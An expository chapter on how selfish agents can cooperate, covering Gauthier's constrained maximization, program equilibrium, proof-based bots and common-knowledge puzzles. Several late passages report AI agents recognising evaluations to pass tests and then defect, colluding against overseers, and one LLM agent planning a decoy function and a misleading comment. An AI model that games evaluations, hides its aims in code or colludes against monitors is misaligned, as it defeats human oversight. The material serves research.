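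Two selfish agents need either enforcement or a series of swaps to trade with each other. Knowing each other's motives does not help them complete a single swap, and neither does taking turns. In a series of swaps, a little doubt about each other's motives can help.

### Gauthier's case for a cooperative disposition

So far, the agents' motives have been fixed. But if half the population are conditional cooperators and everyone can recognise motives perfectly, conditional cooperators average 4 points and selfish agents get 2. An agent that cared only about points might therefore wish it were a conditional cooperator.

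The philosopher David Gauthier made this idea the basis of a moral theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He started from a challenge in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where a "Fool" asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, explains that Hobbes gave a political answer, a sovereign powerful enough to enforce agreements. Gauthier wanted a moral answer, in which people work out that becoming the kind of people who keep agreements is in their interest.

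He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always takes the action with the highest payoff for itself. A constrained maximizer cooperates with partners that it expects to cooperate, even though it would gain by exploiting them, and defects against the rest. Unlike the conditional cooperator in the running example, a constrained maximizer has no aversion to exploiting anyone. Its payoffs are those of a selfish agent, so when it shares, it accepts a payoff of 6 when it could get 9.

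If everyone's disposition were fully visible, constrained maximizers would share with each other and could not be exploited. Gauthier assumes instead that people are "translucent", so others can partly detect their dispositions. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and share with probability p, and otherwise both withhold. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, it mistakes the other for a cooperator and is exploited with probability q.

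Every agent gets 2 if nobody reveals. A constrained maximizer gets 4 more when it shares and 3 less when it is exploited, so it expects

2 + 4rp − 3(1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximizer gets 7 more when it exploits someone, so it expects

2 + 7rq.

The constrained maximizer does better if 4rp > 7rq + 3(1 − r)q. Dividing both sides by 4rq gives the condition

p/q > 7/4 + 3(1 − r)/(4r).

Gauthier states his condition on a scale where exploiting a partner is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. If mutual cooperation is worth c and mutual defection d, it becomes

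p/q > (1 − d)/(c − d) + (1 − r)d/[r(c − d)].

If we add 1 to the payoffs of the running example and divide by 10, they become 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 on this scale. With half the population disposed to cooperate, the right-hand side is 1.75 + 0.75 = 2.5. Constrained maximizers must therefore be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited by a straightforward maximizer.

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed |
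|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 8.5 |
| 25 per cent | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 2.5 |
| 90 per cent | 1.83 |
| Almost all | 1.75 |

Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. In an evenly divided population, constrained maximizers have an expected payoff of 3.3 and straightforward maximizers 2.7. If recognition is poorer, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.3, the expected payoffs are 2.75 and 3.05, so the cooperative disposition is no longer the better one.

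Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to this model, in which one constrained maximizer reveals but the other fails to recognise it as one and withholds. In the running example, such accidents do not weaken Gauthier's case, because the two agents get −1 and 9, an average of 4, which is more than the 2 each gets if both withhold.

Franssen still thinks the argument fails as an account of strategic choice, because it arguably applies only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats r as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they all choose. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, an agent does better as a constrained maximizer only if more than a quarter of the others are constrained maximizers too. If everyone starts out selfish, nobody gains by being the first to change.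 Choosing a disposition is then an assurance game like the one between conditional cooperators, with one equilibrium in which everyone is constrained and another in which nobody is.

Gauthier later moved toward this view. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he decided that a theory of rational cooperation has to solve an assurance game, not the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why keep the disposition at the moment of choice?

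MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, acquiring the disposition is rational because no other disposition an agent could have in practice would bring it more. Second, once an agent has the disposition, acting on it towards similar agents is rational.

Critics object to the second step. Suppose A has become a constrained maximizer, B has recognised this, and B is about to reveal its result. A no longer needs the disposition. It can get 9 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it, so A should now give up the disposition for the same reason it acquired it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about intentions, asking why a player should expect its partner to carry out an intention that the partner would benefit from ignoring.

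Gauthier answers that rational beings can reflect on the way they make decisions and change it. He later drew on Edward McClennen's idea of resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan that it had good reason to adopt. Uzan-Milofsky objects that most people will follow self-interest when it conflicts with mutual advantage, and that calculation alone cannot make them internalise moral rules.

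The objection is weaker against agents whose motives have changed. A conditional cooperator with an aversion of 4 has no reason to reverse its decision, because even at the moment of the swap it prefers sharing (6) to exploiting a fair partner (5). Luck and d'Inverno's agents are of this kind, since they help only when their own motivations favour it. But someone still has to give the agent such a motive, and an owner who cares only about points will want to do so only if Gauthier's condition holds.

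A disposition may also be easier to fix in a program than in a person. An owner can write a rule that the agent will not reconsider, and choosing between programs is then a different decision from choosing whether to reveal. The encyclopedia describes a conditional strategy in this setting as an algorithm that defines a kind of player.

### Danielson's artificial agents

The philosopher Peter Danielson took this approach in *Artificial Morality*. He built programs with moral constraints that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. His players could contain instructions that let other players read and run them, so a player could find out how its partner would respond before making its own move.

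Two of his players cooperate conditionally. The conditional cooperator, a version of Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates if its partner would cooperate in return. The reciprocal cooperator also requires that the partner would defect in response to defection, so it exploits a partner that cooperates unconditionally.

With the payoffs of the running example, each program in the left-hand column gets the following against the program at the top:

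| | Always reveals | Always withholds | Conditional | Reciprocal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals | 6 | −1 | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Always withholds | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Conditional | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Reciprocal | 9 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5.75 |

Both conditional programs beat the program that always withholds. The reciprocal cooperator comes first only because it scores 9 against the program that always reveals. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes rational agents will be kind, but the harsher rule can protect cooperation. In a population of conditional cooperators, programs that always reveal do as well as everyone else and can become common. A program that always withholds could then invade by exploiting them. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by lowering the scores of programs that cooperate with everybody.

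A program that tries to predict its partner may never reach a decision, because the partner may be trying to predict it too. Danielson wrote approximations of both conditional programs. These approximations cooperate with copies of themselves, but they cannot handle every possible partner.

An encyclopedia article also called *Artificial Morality* observes that early researchers in this area expected ethics to produce cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists consider impossible. Ken Binmore and Brian Skyrms later set more modest aims. Danielson's results do not refute game theory, because his programs play a different game. In the original dilemma, A's choice does not affect B's. When programs can run one another, an owner who installs a program that always withholds also causes partners that cooperate only conditionally to withhold.

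### Pretending to be a cooperator

Gauthier's argument depends entirely on partners detecting whether an agent is disposed to cooperate. An agent that looks like a cooperator gets its partner's result, and then loses 3 if it shares its own. It therefore does best by looking like a cooperator and withholding its result.

In Gauthier's condition, mimicry raises q. In the running example, p/q must exceed 1.75 for the cooperative disposition to do better, even when almost everyone is a cooperator. If mimics are as convincing as genuine cooperators, p/q is only 1. Even imperfect mimicry can be enough, because straightforward maximizers do better in any population once mimics pass as cooperators more than four-sevenths (57 per cent) as often as genuine cooperators do.

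Suppose genuine cooperators recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and a mimic deceives them 50 per cent of the time. In a population with 90 per cent cooperators, the expected payoff is 4.73 for a cooperator and 5.15 for a mimic. Owners who notice this will switch to mimics, which further lowers the payoff of the remaining cooperators.

One reply is that pretence takes effort. A mimic has to work out what a genuine cooperator would do and hide its real aims. If this effort lowers its score by more than 0.42 points per swap, the mimic in the last example does worse than a cooperator. Such losses are plausible for people, whose feelings are hard to hide, and for firms or governments that may have to deliberate in public. It is less clear why pretence would be hard for a computer program, which may need only a few additional instructions.

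Defenders can also point out that Danielson's players examine the procedure that will determine a partner's move, so a program that would withhold cooperation at the last moment cannot pass as a cooperator. This defence relies more on proof of what a program will do than on knowledge of its motives, and it doesn't help agents that can observe only each other's words and past actions.

A further reply is that cooperators will become more careful as mimics become more common. Suppose each cooperator can give up 0.3 points to run a check that always identifies a mimic, and let f be the proportion of mimics. Cooperators that trust everyone expect 6 − 7f points, while those that check expect 6 − 4f − 0.3, so checking is worthwhile only if f is above 10 per cent. If mimics are rarer than that, cooperators stop checking and mimics can spread again. Checking may therefore limit mimicry but is unlikely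 to eliminate it.

If an agent must give up more than about 1.7 points to use the check, cooperators as a group never benefit from it. They do better to trust everyone when mimics make up less than four-sevenths of the population, and to withhold from everyone when mimics are more common.

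## The view that agents must be able to read each other's programs

A mimic can copy a cooperator's words and past behaviour, but this doesn't help if its partner can read the code that will choose the mimic's next move. On this view, an agent needs to know its partner's decision procedure, the rule the partner will use to choose whether to reveal or withhold, and not what the partner wants. It can safely deal with a selfish partner whose program will reveal, but not with a conditional cooperator whose program will withhold out of caution.

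Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the idea to the 1980s, when Binmore considered games in which computer programs exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play. Binmore still thought it irrational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Howard and McAfee each described a program that cooperates with itself and that no partner can exploit.

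### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

Suppose the owners of A and B each submit a program, and each program reads the other's code before revealing or withholding. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither owner can gain by replacing only their own program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a program equilibrium as an ordinary equilibrium in a game in which each player chooses a program.

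The program in Tennenholtz's example compares its partner's code with its own. It reveals its results if the two are identical and withholds them otherwise. If both owners submit this program, each gets 6. If B's owner submits anything else, A's program withholds, so B gets 2 by withholding or −1 by revealing. Neither owner can gain by switching programs, so two selfish agents share their results in a single swap.

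The size of the prize makes no difference, as with exchange through a trustworthy third party. No program will put B ahead of a partner that reveals only to its exact copy, so B's owner can either use that copy and get 6 or use another program and get at most 2.

However, the arrangement is fragile. If B's programmer adds a comment that doesn't change what the program does, the two programs no longer match, both withhold, and each owner gets 2. The same happens if two firms write the same rule in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An owner could give its program a list of others to accept, but somebody would have to examine them all in advance.

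### Running the partner's program

A program could instead find out what its partner will do by running the partner's code. But two programs that do this can get stuck, like Danielson's players, because each simulation starts another.

A program can avoid this by testing its partner against something simpler. One program that Duclaux and colleagues study runs its partner against a program that always reveals, then copies the partner's move. This test always produces an answer, but another program in their collection exploits it. The exploiter reveals only to programs that would reveal to both a partner that always reveals and one that always withholds. It reveals in the test, so the tester reveals in the real swap. There the exploiter withholds, because the tester would not reveal to a partner that always withholds. The tester gets −1 and the exploiter gets 9.

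Caspar Oesterheld and others have studied programs that simulate one another. The endless chain of simulations stops if each program sometimes reveals without simulating its partner. Suppose each program does this 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. The chain then ends after 20 programs on average. The last one reveals and all the others copy it, so both agents get 6. A program that always withholds gets only (0.05 × 9) + (0.95 × 2) = 2.35 against such a program, so an owner has no reason to submit it. The method fails, though, if a program can tell when it is being simulated.

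### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues let programs reason about each other's code. Their program FairBot reveals if it can prove that its partner will reveal to it, and withholds otherwise. A proof here is a finite series of steps from the axioms of arithmetic. A program's code can be written as a number, so a statement about what the program will do can be written as a statement about numbers.

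FairBot can easily prove that a program that always reveals will reveal. It finds no such proof for a program that always withholds, because the claim would be false and a sound system of axioms proves only true statements. FairBot therefore never reveals to a partner that withholds.

When two such programs meet, each will reveal only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that both will reveal, even though it seems that neither can go first and mutual withholding looks just as consistent. By this theorem, if a system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

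For two proof-seeking programs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let S be the statement "A reveals and B reveals".
2. A's code makes A reveal if there is a proof that B reveals, and B's code makes B reveal if there is a proof that A reveals. Both facts follow from reading the code.
3. Suppose that S has a proof. Then there is a proof that A reveals and a proof that B reveals.
4. Each program would find the proof about its partner and reveal, so S would be true.
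5. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
7. Each program finds a proof that its partner will reveal, so both reveal.

There is no endless regress because neither program has to run the other. Each searches for a finite proof, and such a proof exists.

A consistent system cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable. The assumption in Löb's theorem is therefore not met automatically, though it seems obvious and may make the sixth step look like a trick. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". If L is provable, the system can prove that it is, and combining this with L gives a proof of S. By the theorem's assumption, S is then true. The system has therefore proved that if L is provable, S is true.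 This is L itself, so L is provable and S follows.

The same reasoning doesn't make the programs withhold, because they withhold only if their search fails, not if they find a proof that their partner will withhold. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) considers the reverse program, which reveals unless it can prove that its partner will withhold. Löb's theorem now provides a proof that two copies of this program withhold from each other, so they do, even though the program seems more cooperative than the first.

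Duclaux and colleagues worked out that the proof-seeking program withholds when it meets this apparently kinder one, which reveals. The proof-seeking program gets 9 and the kinder one gets −1. Swapping the words "reveal" and "withhold" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. The proof-seeking program never reveals to a partner that withholds, so it must be the one that withholds.

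Unlike programs that look for exact copies, two versions of FairBot can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages and, in many cases, different axioms. But FairBot also reveals to a program that would reveal to anyone, even though it could get 9 by withholding. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before revealing, also requires a proof that its partner would withhold from a program that always withholds. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does, and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

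A real program cannot search forever for a proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the argument to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and shows that they still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues used a computer to check their version of this result. They say running the searches would be impractical, so they deduce what the programs would do instead of running them. Length limits also complicate PrudentBot, which sometimes has to prove that another program's search will fail. Whether two copies of PrudentBot with the same limit cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about the length of such proofs.

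### When a program knows only part of its partner's code

Agents seldom see each other's complete code. An agent may know only which company built its partner, or how the partner answers test questions. To study such cases, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief that assigns a probability to each program its partner might be running. The belief depends on the partner's actual program but may not identify it.

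A proof-seeking program can then check each possible partner in turn and add up the probabilities of those that it can prove would reveal to it. It reveals if the total reaches a caution threshold. Suppose that the only possible programs are this one and one that always withholds. A partner running the first program looks 85 per cent likely to be cooperative, and a partner running the second looks 60 per cent likely. If A runs the cautious program, B's owner gets the following:

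| A's caution threshold | B runs the cautious program with the same threshold | B runs the program that always withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, A reveals to both programs, so B's owner does better to submit the one that withholds. With a threshold of 0.9, A reveals to neither. B gains by cooperating only if the threshold is above 0.6 and no higher than 0.85. Even with a threshold in that range, A would reveal and get −1 if B found a way to make its withholding program look 85 per cent likely to be cooperative.

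Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about the extreme case, in which both players have undetectable deviations. This means that whatever program a player submits, the player could instead submit one that looks the same to its partner but makes whichever move the player prefers. In this case, the equilibria in which neither player randomises have exactly the same outcomes in the program game as in the ordinary game.

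Suppose, for contradiction, that two selfish agents are in a program equilibrium in which both reveal. A's owner can replace A's program with one that withholds but that B can't distinguish from the original. B's program receives the same information as before, so it still reveals, and A gets 9 instead of 6. The original pair was therefore not in equilibrium, which leaves mutual withholding as the only equilibrium.

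Suppose B can observe only a message in which A claims to be a conditional cooperator. A's owner can attach the same message to a program that reveals information or to one that withholds it, so the message cannot sustain sharing between selfish agents. If both agents really are conditional cooperators, sharing is already an equilibrium of the ordinary game, but B still can't tell from the message whether A is one. An agent that needs to know its partner's motives therefore needs evidence that a defector could not produce equally well.

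Testing a partner has the same weakness if the partner can recognise a test. A program could share its results in a hundred trial swaps and withhold them in the real one. Duclaux and colleagues relate this to the concern that AI models may notice when someone is evaluating them.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem does not apply when some deviations are visible. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations to see how much agents must know about each other in that case. They used eight programs, including ones that always reveal, always withhold, simulate their partner or look for proofs. Each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player that exploited its partner got 3, and the partner got −1.

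The researchers measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that a program's information removes. Programs were more likely to confuse partners that resembled each other in either behavior or code. The researchers looked for equilibria at each level of transparency and simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common.

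| Caution threshold | Transparency needed if similar behaviour causes confusion | Transparency needed if similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the levels in the table, no equilibrium was fully cooperative, and almost all populations ended in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges, populations instead cycled between programs, with some cooperation. At or above those levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation. More cautious programs needed more information, and programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

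At full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations became fully cooperative, and the proof-seeking program survived in every one. When the researchers added two programs, one of which cooperated with everyone except the proof-seeking program, the figure was still 97.5 per cent.

The sharp thresholds are less certain than the general pattern because they depend on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation at full transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold at partial transparency. The simulations also began with random mixtures of eight hand-picked programs, several of them inclined to cooperate. A population that began with almost all defectors might develop differently.

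Duclaux and colleagues caution that this cooperation could also be harmful. Some safety methods rely on AI agents to check one another's work, and agents that know more about each other may find it easier to collude against their overseers.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can read and write code without searching for formal proofs. To test how well they understand it, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and descriptive class names removed, and 84 per cent with almost every name replaced by a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes with programs that included random choices.

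Agents that judged both cooperators and defectors correctly 88 per cent of the time might be accurate enough to support cooperation in Gauthier's model. Two cooperators would recognise each other 77 per cent of the time, and a defector would deceive a cooperator 12 per cent of the time. The ratio of the first figure to the second is about 6.5, well above the 2.5 needed in an evenly divided population. But the test programs were not designed to mislead a reader, as a real defector's program might be.

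The researchers then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy and turned it into code. The new programs could read each other before playing ten rounds. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid, where taking a coin of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose 2 points. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

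Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others were told to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third group was invited to deceive opponents where this would help. All three groups generally scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost some points to exploitation, but not many. According to GPT-4o's classification of the programs, the deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones to use feints often. Even so, they did not score much better than their opponents.

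Publishing code can expose an agent to exploitation. In the coin game, one deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always followed a predictable rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program predicted the move but contained neither the decoy nor the comment.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to calculate which groups would spread in a larger population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In the coin game, agents told only to maximise their score replaced both other groups.

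These results give only limited support to the idea that reading code makes cooperation possible. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied on variants of tit for tat, which depends on repeated rounds and would not help in a single swap.

In a separate experiment that tested code reading more directly, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were meant to compare their code and cooperate if it was similar enough. Although the model wrote the two programs in each pair independently, they cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves over ten matches of 20 rounds. After a round in which both had cooperated, both did so again in 305 of 306 cases. This shows that a language model can write programs that cooperate despite small differences in their code, but not that it would choose to, because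 the instructions encouraged this.

### Neural networks and substituted programs

Most current AI agents are neural networks rather than short programs, and their behaviour depends on huge numbers of learned parameters. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that other agents can't interpret these parameters. They instead have language models write an agent's strategy as source code and revise it in response to its partner's code. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where agents have less reason to deceive each other than in the running example.

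Even ordinary code can be unreadable. Lin and colleagues point out that no method can determine what every possible program will do. Defenders of program reading can answer that an agent doesn't need to understand every program, because it can withhold cooperation from any it can't understand. Owners then have a reason to write clear programs. A neural network could also leave the swap to a ten-line program that its partner can read.

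But the partner must then be sure that this short program controls the swap. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the researchers' own software ran the code the agents submitted. Two firms that deal over the internet have no such guarantee, and either could show one program and run another. If B's owner can switch programs without A noticing, the owner has an undetectable deviation, and a selfish owner will use it.

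A check does not have to be perfect to prevent this. Suppose a check before the swap detects a substituted program with probability c, and that A withholds if it does. If B's owner substitutes a program that withholds, it expects 2c + 9(1 − c) = 9 − 7c, compared with 6 for running the program it showed. Substitution leaves the owner worse off if c is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. To deter an owner that values winning at 8, c must be above two-thirds. Motives are irrelevant only if agents can be certain which program will run. Otherwise, A again needs some idea of how much its partner could gain by cheating.

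B's owner could also give random numbers to a swap program that works correctly, just as it could give them to a third party. To rule this out, A would have to check either the result or the code and data that produced it.

### Choosing among many equilibria

Readable programs make sharing possible but don't guarantee it. If A's program always withholds, B can do no better than to withhold too, so two programs that always withhold are in equilibrium no matter how transparent they are. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, populations usually escaped this outcome because successful programs gradually spread. Two owners who each submit a program only once can't rely on that process.

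There are also many unequal equilibria. Suppose A's owner proposes a pair of programs under which B always reveals and A reveals only 60 per cent of the time, with each program withholding if the other is not the one specified. A's expected payoff is then (0.6 × 6) + (0.4 × 9) = 7.2, and B's is (0.6 × 6) − 0.4 = 3.2. B would get only 2 by refusing, so this pair is an equilibrium. But B's owner could propose the same arrangement with the roles reversed. If each owner submits the program that favours its own agent, neither program is paired with the one it specifies, and both withhold. The owners therefore still have to negotiate over which programs to use.

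## How far the knowledge must be shared

Agents that can't read each other's programs may still know each other's motives. But even if A and B each know the other is a conditional cooperator, they can fail to cooperate, because each must predict what the other will do, and that depends on what the other knows.

With an aversion of 4, a conditional cooperator reveals only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that its partner will reveal too. Any of the following doubts, if held with a probability of 30 per cent, is enough to stop it:

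1. A doubts that B knows A's motive. If B took A for a selfish agent, B would withhold. A is therefore at most 70 per cent sure that B will reveal, so A withholds.
2. A has no such doubt, but B thinks A may have it. B is then at most 70 per cent sure that A will reveal, so B withholds.
3. B has no such doubt either, but A thinks B may have it. A withholds again.

In the third case, A knows B's motive and knows that B knows A's. A is unsure only whether B knows that A knows that B knows A's motive. If B does not know that A is worried, B reveals and ends with −1. A 20 per cent doubt at any step would do no harm, because the agent could still be 80 per cent sure of its partner.

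Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange states of shared knowledge in levels. At level 1 everyone knows a fact, at level 2 everyone knows that everyone knows it, and common knowledge requires every level. Some tasks need only a few levels, while for others no finite number is enough. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) gives an example of the first kind, a card game in which one player can make a helpful move safely only if she knows what her partner will infer from it.

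### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the standard example of such a task in 1978. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured.

General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it has arrived, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation has arrived, so A must confirm that too. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but the next level is always missing.

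Halpern and Moses prove that no plan can work. If some number of delivered messages were enough, there would be a smallest such number. The general who sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack only together, the other general must attack even if the last message never reaches him. That message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. Zero messages cannot be enough either, because B would never hear of the attack. The only plans that rule out a lone attack are therefore those under which nobody ever attacks.

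They also prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, the attack is common knowledge. But if messages can fail, they can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. Agents with a shared clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but they can't make A's motives common knowledge by sending each other such messages.

Guaranteed message delivery doesn't create common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain, because everyone's information would have to change at the same moment. *Common knowledge revisited* notes that each agent must learn infinitely many new facts at that moment. Halpern and Moses conclude that practical networks cannot, strictly speaking, create common knowledge. Networks can often achieve weaker states, such as one that lets all agents act within a fixed time of one another.

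The generals insist on certainty, whereas a conditional cooperator needs to be only 75 per cent sure. That might seem to remove the difficulty.

### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a willingness to take risks may not be enough for coordination. In the game, two players face one of two possible situations, and only one of them learns which. Their computers then exchange automatic confirmations until a message is lost.

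The same result holds with the payoffs of the running example. Suppose it is common knowledge that B is a conditional cooperator. A is equally likely to be selfish or a conditional cooperator, and only A knows which. If A is selfish, it sends nothing and withholds. If A is a conditional cooperator, its program sends B a verifiable proof of this. B's program confirms receipt, A's program confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses one message in a hundred, and the exchange stops at the first loss.

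1. Suppose B has received nothing. Either A is selfish, or the network lost the proof. The chance that A is a conditional cooperator is 0.005/0.505, or about 1 per cent, so B withholds.
2. Suppose A has sent the proof but received no confirmation. The network either lost the proof, with probability 0.01, or delivered it and lost the confirmation, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that the proof arrived is therefore 0.0099/0.0199, or 49.7 per cent. If it didn't arrive, B withholds. A is less than 50 per cent sure that B will reveal, so A withholds too.
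3. Suppose B has received the proof and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. By the same calculation, the chance that the confirmation arrived is 49.7 per cent. If it didn't, A withholds, so B does as well.

The same argument applies to any number of messages, so the agents never share. If A is a conditional cooperator, an average of 99 messages get through before one fails, and at least ten get through 90 per cent of the time. The agents still get only the 2 each that they would get without communicating.

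A more reliable network would not let them share unless it never lost a message. If the network loses a proportion e of messages, the chance that an unconfirmed message arrived is (1 − e)/(2 − e), which is below one half however small e is. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity between common knowledge and any finite number of levels of knowledge. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds with more realistic message timing and in some cases with more than two players.

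The result depends on the payoffs. The textbook version assumes that a player loses more by taking the risky action alone than it gains by taking it with its partner. In the running example, a conditional cooperator that reveals ends up 3 worse off if its partner withholds and only 1 better off if its partner reveals. But an agent whose aversion to exploiting a fair partner is 10 needs to be only 30 per cent sure that its partner will reveal. If it has received no confirmation, a 49.7 per cent chance that B has the proof is enough, and the argument fails at its second step. Agents with a stronger aversion therefore need to know less about each other's knowledge.

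The endless confirmations can also make A less confident that the proof arrived. Suppose that A's program sends the proof once and B's program is not designed to reply. A expects no reply, so it remains 99 per cent sure that the proof arrived. A can reveal, and B can reveal if it has the proof, which gives A an expected payoff of (0.99 × 6) − 0.01 = 5.93. When confirmations are automatic, a missing one lowers A's confidence from 99 per cent to less than 50 per cent.

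### When near-certainty is enough

In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet found a better way to approximate common knowledge. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) explains that they kept every level of the chain but required strong belief at each one instead of knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it is true with probability at least p, everyone thinks with probability at least p that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. When p is close to 1, agents can behave approximately as they would with common knowledge.

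*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) describes Monderer and Samet's shortcut for establishing common p-belief without checking infinitely many levels. The shortcut is to find an event such that, whenever it happens, every agent is at least p sure that it has happened and at least p sure of the fact in question. If A sends a single proof and B never replies, the arrival of the proof is such an event. B is certain of it and A is 99 per cent sure, so A's motive is common 0.99-belief, which is well above 0.75.

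With endless confirmations, no event meets the condition for any p of one half or more. The agents are certain at many levels, but at the next level one agent's confidence drops to 49.7 per cent. Slight uncertainty at every level is much less harmful than one large drop at a high level.

A mediator can create common p-belief too. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose C verifies that A and B are both conditional cooperators and sends each a separate message saying so. An agent that receives the message is 99 per cent sure that its partner has too. In the running example, this works if the network loses no more than a quarter of its messages. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) applies common p-belief to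 repeated dealings in which agents don't know how much their partners value the future.

Public announcements work even better, as Halpern and Moses illustrate with a puzzle about muddy children. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows this. Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. Without further information, they answer "no" every time.

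Now suppose the father first tells them, in front of each other, that at least one of them is muddy. Both still answer "no" to his first question. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have known at once that he was the muddy one, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer "yes" to the second question. The father told them something they both already knew, but he made it common knowledge. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

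A shared record can create common knowledge among programs, as the father did among the children. Halpern and Moses note that if processors base their knowledge on a memory they all share, anything that one of them knows is common knowledge. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) adds that agents can easily work out what has been announced publicly, whereas working out common knowledge in general can take a lot of computation.

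A and B could therefore post the evidence about their motives on a board that both read, but they would then need the same shared knowledge about who has read the board. If A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B hasn't read it, A withholds, as in the first of the three doubts. Designers could avoid this by building the information into the agents beforehand. Halpern and Moses compare such facts to the meaning of a red light, which is common knowledge among licensed drivers.

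### How many steps people and language models take

The email game also assumes that agents reason through every step of the argument. Suppose instead that each agent reveals as soon as it knows its partner's motive, so B needs one message and A needs none. An agent that reasons one step further will see that A should wait for a confirmation. Each extra step of reasoning by both agents adds one message that must get through before they share. Agents that reason five steps further need six messages, and all six arrive 94 per cent of the time.

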